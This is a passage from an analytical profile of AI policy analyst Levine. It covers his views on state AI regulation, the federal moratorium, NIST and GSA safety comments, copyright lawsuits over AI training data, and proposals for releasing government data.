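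The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier put the case more forcefully in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). They argued that states can act quickly, respond to local needs and try different rules that Congress might later copy. They rejected complaints about a patchwork of laws because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs deal with local rules, and AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. They also thought safety rules can direct innovation without stopping it, as when drug companies must develop medicines that are safe and effective. Their greatest concern was the power of the largest AI companies, which they said only the states were in a position to check.

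Their comparison with other industries is weaker than it looks because AI has no comparable federal standard. The federal government sets the main safety standards for cars and approves new drugs, and states regulate around those decisions. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes the traditional division for cars, in which Washington oversees vehicle safety, states license drivers and cities manage the roads. The lack of a federal standard for AI makes state action more urgent, but it also means each state may try to write the equivalent of a national standard by itself.

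Levine has no known reply to Sanders and Schneier, but his earlier paper answers part of their argument. He agrees that state lawmakers are closer to their constituents, but says that experiments with digital products spill across state borders. People in Utah could have to live with the results of California's experiment without having voted for it. This objection is strong against state rules on how companies build AI models, which are the same product everywhere, but much weaker against rules on local uses. CSMaP, a New York University research center, gives the example of bills that would require medical insurers to have a person review an AI model's decision to deny a claim. A state can enforce such a rule on insurers within its borders. CSMaP also concedes that many state proposals are misguided.

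The disagreement does not follow party lines. Cochrane, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued in a Fox News opinion article that Congress should block only high-risk state bills and otherwise leave states free until it passes a full federal framework.

### The moratorium and the laws that followed

Levine's paper came out during a fight in Congress over whether states should be able to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tried a compromise that cut the period to five years, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the original provision would have removed state rules without supplying federal ones, and concluded that universal preemption was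 probably unnecessary for the time being.

Levine has no known public position on the moratorium. His paper never mentions it, although the Senate was considering it at the time. He explains that Congress could preempt conflicting state laws on AI audits, but he addresses his advice to state lawmakers and asks them to hold back voluntarily. That advice does not establish that he wants Congress to impose a moratorium.

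President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, with an executive order that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, as quoted by WLF (2026), a free-market legal group. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration went to court. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's act, the first time it had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until the state's 2026 legislative session ended. The Foundation for American Innovation connected the federal intervention with the arguments of Dean Ball, one of its senior fellows, and not with Levine's paper.

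In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt some state laws and require developers to disclose information, and most of its main provisions would expire after a set period. Congress was still considering several AI bills in September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

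States have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

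Levine has no known published comment on these three laws. His warning about capture fits them less well than it fits Colorado's act, because New York's revenue threshold puts the cost on the largest companies rather than startups. His doubts about state capacity apply more directly, because Illinois will need someone to judge whether an auditor has examined a frontier model properly, and few people have the skills to do that.

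### AI safety and transparency

Levine has written about AI safety mainly as a matter of technical standards and government contracts. President Biden had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, to write guidance on safe and secure AI. In February 2024, while he was still at AAF, Levine and Danny Doherty sent NIST comments on the effort. They welcomed it and wanted flexible guidance that drew on methods companies already used, such as labels that record where an image came from.

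Their most specific proposal concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They wanted to reserve that term for tests of security, privacy and intellectual property, and to use "AI testing" for checks on whether a model works properly and produces safe outputs. The distinction would keep worries about offensive or false answers from drawing attention away from ordinary cybersecurity. But some problems belong in both groups. A jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, is a security flaw that can lead directly to a harmful output, such as help with a cyberattack.

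Levine and Doherty also advised NIST to leave liability for harmful content to courts and Congress. In *Federal AI Action*, his American Action Forum summary of the comments, Levine called the harms serious, citing deepfake pornography of high school students and a fake recording of Biden telling voters to stay home, but he still wanted NIST to wait. Two years later Congress had passed very little on AI, so such advice can leave a gap for years.

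In 2026, Levine and five colleagues commented on a draft contract clause for AI that federal agencies buy through the General Services Administration (GSA). They supported secure purchasing but thought the clause covered too many problems at once. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, they proposed a short list of fixed requirements on government data, privacy and incident reporting. Agencies would add other terms based on how they planned to use a system and how risky that use was. They also wanted limits on the technical documents agencies could demand.

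This is a sensible way to treat a translation tool differently from software that helps decide who gets benefits. It would also suit companies that sell AI to the government, several of which support FAI. GSA softened the clause in June, and the new version protects trade secrets from the documentation rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). There is no evidence that FAI's comment caused the change.

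Levine was more critical of the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in March 2026 that would have the FTC set rules for what companies must tell the public about how they train and test the largest models. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), he said the bill was less about transparency than about creating "further avenues for litigation against the technology itself." He also thought it ran counter to the White House's goals.

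Supporters told Bloomberg Government that disclosure would push companies to compete on safety, and that a federal rule would standardize what many already publish. Don Beyer, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, said companies would not have to reveal their algorithms. Levine's concern is plausible, since details about training data could help copyright owners who are suing AI companies. Whether that is a fault in the bill depends on the merit of those lawsuits, because disclosure would help courts reach the right result if the claims are sound. Levine did not say in his remark what kind of transparency rule he would accept, though in the Cato paper he had called transparency a potentially important tool.

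Levine has no known publications on the risk of an AI catastrophe or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of his colleagues work on advanced AI more directly. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (November 2026), Hammond renamed FAI's AI policy program and focused it on systems that may soon surpass people in every kind of thinking. The change is not evidence that Levine shares Hammond's expectations.

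## Copyright and access to data for AI

Eight months before the Cato Institute published his paper on state and local rules, Levine (2024) warned in *To Support AI, Defend the Open Internet and Fair Use* that copyright lawsuits from newspapers, record labels and individual creators "could end the AI age before it begins." He considered these lawsuits a larger threat to AI than regulation. He developed the argument with Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel, who once led Google's public policy work on AI. FAI published their main paper, *Copyright, AI, and Great Power Competition*, in early 2025. Authors Alliance credits the paper to both of them in *Book Talk*, an announcement of an event about it.

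### Lawsuits and the race with China

AI models need a great deal of training data, and developers copy much of it from the web without asking its owners. *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers will have used all the public text people have written.

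Copyright owners are suing nearly every leading American AI developer. Levine counted 32 active suits in October 2024 and at least 39 in March 2025, and he and Hwang put the number above 40 that June. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, Getty Images, authors and record companies. They say copying a work into a training set without permission infringes copyright. They want damages, and some also want courts to make developers destroy datasets and retrain or destroy their models.

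Levine and Hwang argue that Chinese developers face fewer limits. China's 2023 rules require companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public to respect copyright and filter out politically unacceptable material. But the rules exempt models built for industry or research, and models unavailable to the public there. Cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen also collect public data for developers. If American courts side with copyright owners, Chinese companies could go on using material that American companies could not. The United States might then lose its lead in AI and some of its military advantage, because the Defense Department adapts commercial models.

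The evidence about China does not fully support this. Being exempt from the 2023 rules does not exempt a developer from China's copyright law. Hwang and Levine's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported training a model on Anna's Archive, a "shadow library" that offers free copies of books, including pirated ones. They concede that this technically broke China's rules, since DeepSeek serves the Chinese public, so the example shows weak enforcement more than permissive law.

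Some American developers used shadow libraries, as DeepSeek did. Levine (2025) wrote in *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright* that American firms had avoided them for fear of liability, though he acknowledged exceptions. One exception was Meta, which used the shadow library Library Genesis to train its Llama models despite the risk of a lawsuit. Levine and Hwang discussed Meta's use of the library on The Dynamist, FAI's podcast, and the episode's summary presents it as a sign of how desperate American companies are for data.

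Levine and Hwang also fear that developers will leave for Japan, Singapore or Israel, which have changed their copyright laws to allow training. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, has noted that firms could train abroad and use the models at home. Americans would then keep access to the technology, which reduces the danger to national security, but the country could still lose investment and jobs. Creators might gain nothing from a strict American rule if developers could avoid it this way. Moving would be expensive, however, since by Hwang and Levine's own figure the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputers.

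Creators' advocates deny that copyright endangers American leadership. A contributor to DC Journal argued that nobody needs to copy music to protect national security, and that song generators such as Suno and Udio compete with the musicians whose work they copy. This objection is strong for music and weaker for general language models, which the military uses, but Levine wants the same legal protection for both.

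### Fair use in the courts

The developers' main defense is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Levine relies on cases where courts protected new technology. The Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for its Betamax video recorder because the machine had substantial lawful uses. An appeals court let Google scan millions of books for a search tool that does not let people read them in full. Another appeals court let the company Connectix copy PlayStation software to learn how it worked, so that people could play PlayStation games on a computer. Hwang and Levine say that AI models likewise learn the functional patterns of language from books, and that nobody will use a chatbot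 to read all of Harry Potter.

These precedents fit the purpose of AI training better than its effect on the market. Google's book search cannot write a competing book, whereas Hwang and Levine accept that people may use AI to produce work in the same market as a reporter or a programmer. Levine had argued in March 2025 that it was too early to know how AI would affect artists, but that the early signs were good. He cited a 2023 study in which people rated AI art below human art, record media revenues, and the more than 60 percent of independent musicians who were using new tools in their work. But AI art has improved since 2023, and total revenue does not show how much artists receive.

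In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training AI on books was fair use, as Levine had argued. The judges differed on pirated copies, according to *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025). The *Kadrey* judge found no problem with Meta's use of shadow libraries, while the *Bartz* judge held that Anthropic had acted unlawfully by downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. Hwang and Levine's article came out on June 30, days after both rulings, but treated the two cases as undecided.

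Meta's victory was narrow. Judge Vince Chhabria said the authors had offered too little evidence that AI-generated books would hurt their sales, but he also said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. A contributor to DC Journal quotes him as calling the industry's warnings that copyright would stop AI development "ridiculous" and saying that companies will find a way to pay for copyrighted works if they need them as much as they claim.

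These trial judges' decisions do not bind other courts. Carrier and Slater reported that by October 2025, more than 50 copyright cases against AI developers were pending.

### The cost of losing

Copyright owners can win damages without proving that they lost money. A court can award $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. In 2024 Levine used the maximum to show what the lawsuits might cost. If 15,000 authors with one book each won against OpenAI, they could receive $2.25 billion, about a third of the $6.6 billion OpenAI had just raised. The New York Times claimed that one dataset, Common Crawl, contained 16 million records of its content, which at $150,000 each would come to $2.4 trillion.

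Levine said these sums could result if a judge took a "maximal stance", and they are poor guides to the likely cost. At the minimum of $750 each, the same 16 million records would cost $12 billion, 200 times less than at the maximum. Owners generally must also have registered a work in time to claim such damages.

The best evidence of the real cost is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. It came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, or 2 percent of the maximum statutory damages. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

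The settlement partly bears out Levine's predictions. In March 2025 he warned that the suits could force developers into burdensome settlements. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* (2026), he and Hwang wrote that the litigation had produced some of the largest settlements in copyright history. But Anthropic paid for how it had acquired books, after the judge had accepted the training itself, and the company survived. No leading American developer is known to have gone bankrupt over copyright or moved its training abroad to escape the suits, and American companies still make the strongest models. This doesn't refute Levine's worst predictions, because they were about what would happen if courts rejected fair use.

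### What Levine wants from Congress

In his March 13, 2025, article, Levine asked Congress to write into law that training AI on publicly available data is fair use, and to direct NIST to develop a way for copyright owners to opt out.

Two days later, he made a broader request in Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), addressed to the federal officials who were preparing a national AI plan. The comment has no byline, but the writer mentions his recent paper with Tim Hwang, which identifies him as Levine. He wanted Congress to declare that "all forms of training AI systems are a fair use." He also proposed trade deals to obtain data, a federal data bureau, and a task force of companies, researchers and copyright owners to agree on an opt-out standard.

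Neither version clearly resolves the problem of pirated books. A law that protects all training might still leave a company liable for downloading pirated copies, as in Anthropic's case. The phrase "publicly available" is also unclear, because anyone can download books from a shadow library. Congress would need to say whether a developer must obtain its copies lawfully.

Levine also changed his mind about who should act. In the comment, he said the country could not wait for slow court decisions. By the end of June, he and Hwang wanted Congress "or ideally the courts" to protect AI training. Congress is not known to have passed such a statute.

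Levine would let copyright owners opt out and sell their data through private deals. He rejects two stronger protections: a requirement that developers get every creator's consent, and a compulsory license that would let developers use any work for a fee. He and Hwang doubt that anyone could measure how much each work contributes to a model, get millions of creators to accept one price, or set up a central body to collect the money. The DC Journal contributor who quoted Chhabria replied that new research had shown how to build fully licensed datasets. The contributor added that AI companies already pay for energy and programmers and should pay for creative work too.

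Levine is right that owners could still make private deals under his law, but the deals would be worth less because many owners would have less to bargain with. A newspaper can now offer a developer both access to its articles and protection from a lawsuit. If all training were legal, the newspaper could sell only convenience or access to material the developer could not otherwise reach.

The value of the opt-out depends on whether developers must obey it. Levine's model is robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs (crawlers) may visit on a website. Compliance is voluntary. In March he said robots.txt showed that an opt-out could work on a large scale, but by June he was more doubtful. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Welcome, All Web Crawlers* (2025), he wrote that no uniform or workable standard existed. A website can block crawlers, but its articles may also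 appear on other sites, and no central database records who owns a work or who has opted out. He concluded that lawmakers should solve these problems before writing opt-out rules into law. That order is sensible, but creators would lack a reliable opt-out if Congress legalized training first.

The June article, which is unsigned but refers to Levine's earlier works as the writer's own, also announced that FAI was opening its website to every crawler. The file for crawlers carried the slogan "Train free or die." FAI specifically named Bytespider, the crawler of ByteDance, among those it welcomed, although Levine had wanted to force the Chinese company to sell TikTok. FAI could open its site this way because it wants its ideas to spread and does not depend on selling articles.

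Levine's argument also serves some of FAI's corporate supporters, since copyright owners have sued Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. His opponents have interests too. Shimel, who runs the technology media company Techstrong Group, says in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (2026) that Washington has adopted the AI industry's argument and is asking publishers to finance America's AI race.

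### Who would gain from licensing

In an argument that does not depend on China, Levine wrote in 2024 that large developers could afford to license content and could train on data from their own products, while small companies could not. He was particularly worried about open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because developers in poorer countries use them to avoid the cost of training their own.

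Michael Carrier, an antitrust scholar, and Derek Slater, a technology policy consultant, make this case in more detail. They point out that no complete registry of copyright owners exists, and that most books still under copyright are out of print. Even the comments under a newspaper article belong to the people who wrote them. Only the richest companies could find and pay so many owners. Google and Meta would have fewer owners to find and pay, because their terms of service already let them train on what people post on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. A ban on shadow libraries would help Google further, since it has already scanned 40 million books.

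Carrier and Slater expect most licensing money to go to large media companies rather than artists. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator, trained on more than 2 billion images, became popular. If the company had given its entire value to the artists, they would have received about 50 cents per image. Carrier and Slater estimate that authors will generally receive $1,500 per book under Anthropic's settlement, and that publishers and lawyers will take more than 60 percent of the total.

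This is a better argument for Levine's conclusion than the one about China, because the costs it describes would arise even without a foreign rival. It also fits his wider concern with keeping digital markets open to new companies. But it does not show that free training data would make the AI market competitive, since the largest developers would also save money and would keep their advantages in chips and private data. Carrier and Slater acknowledge that data is only one part of the problem and suggest antitrust and labor law as better tools for limiting corporate power and helping creators.

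### Data from other countries

Levine also wants to give American developers new sources of data. In 2025 he and Hwang wrote a chapter for the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, which FAI released with three other organizations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2025* (2025). In the chapter, rebuilding.tech's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI*, they said leading developers had already used most of the public web and now needed specialized collections that are hard to get.

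They wanted the president to direct the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements, to seek this data from friendly governments. The priorities would be scientific research, health and industrial operations. A presidential commission including leading AI developers would advise on which data to pursue. Agreements could create exceptions to foreign privacy and copyright rules, or the US government could buy or license important data. Where possible, the deals would be exclusive, so that China could not get the same data. Officials would also study how to protect the data from foreign spies.

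Hwang and Levine acknowledged that nobody had tried such a policy for AI training, though trade agreements already protect some cross-border data flows. Health data would probably be the hardest to obtain, because a foreign government would have to explain to its patients why American companies could use their records under weaker privacy rules. Because the commission would include leading developers, it would also risk the regulatory capture that Levine warned about in state AI laws. Exclusive deals are hard to reconcile with his defense of free information on the web.

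### The US Data Accelerator

*The Data Crunch*, a March 2026 paper that the Foundation for American Innovation credits to Levine and Hwang, proposed a US Data Accelerator. This proposal, Levine's most recent, avoids much of the copyright dispute because it concerns data that the federal government already holds. Works that federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States.

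Through the accelerator, the government would work with private partners to release more of its data and prepare it for AI training. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Building the U.S. Data Accelerator* (2026), this would strengthen the data commons, the stock of freely available data for training and improving models. Levine and Hwang argue that Washington has been right to focus on chips so far, but that over the next five years chips may become less scarce and good data harder to find.

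Levine's 2025 comment has an earlier, more concrete version of the idea. He proposed a Bureau of Data Management in the Commerce Department, where technologists and regulatory experts would find valuable government datasets and ask companies which ones they needed most. The bureau would then help publish the data or license it to developers. His examples were archives, legal codes and weather data, and he also wanted state and local governments to take part. Much of the work would be slow because agencies keep data in different formats and under different access rules, and Hwang and Levine say most government data is still on paper in boxes.

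Levine and four colleagues made a related proposal for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to science. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, they recommended a scientific data consortium whose members would access the data through APIs. The APIs would let the department check who was requesting data and limit what they received.

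Privacy would be a much larger problem for the tax returns, medical claims and benefit files that agencies hold than for weather records, which identify nobody. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent, though it has many exceptions. Removing names does not always protect people, because a birth date and a postal code can be enough to identify someone. Models also sometimes memorize and repeat parts of their training data, so an API would not solve the problem if developers could still train on the personal details they received. The safest course would be to start with the kinds of data Levine listed in 2025 and exclude personal records.

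The general idea already had support in Washington. Six days before Levine and Hwang's paper appeared, Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026) described a bill by Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat. Under the bill, NIST would write guidelines for preparing government data for AI, and agencies would apply them. That month the White House also asked Congress to fund federal datasets in forms suitable for AI training. USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government statistics, welcomed the request.

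Federal data would be most useful for specialized work such as weather forecasting and scientific research. It contains few of the novels, songs and news articles at issue in the lawsuits, so developers who want those works would still need a license or a successful fair use defense.
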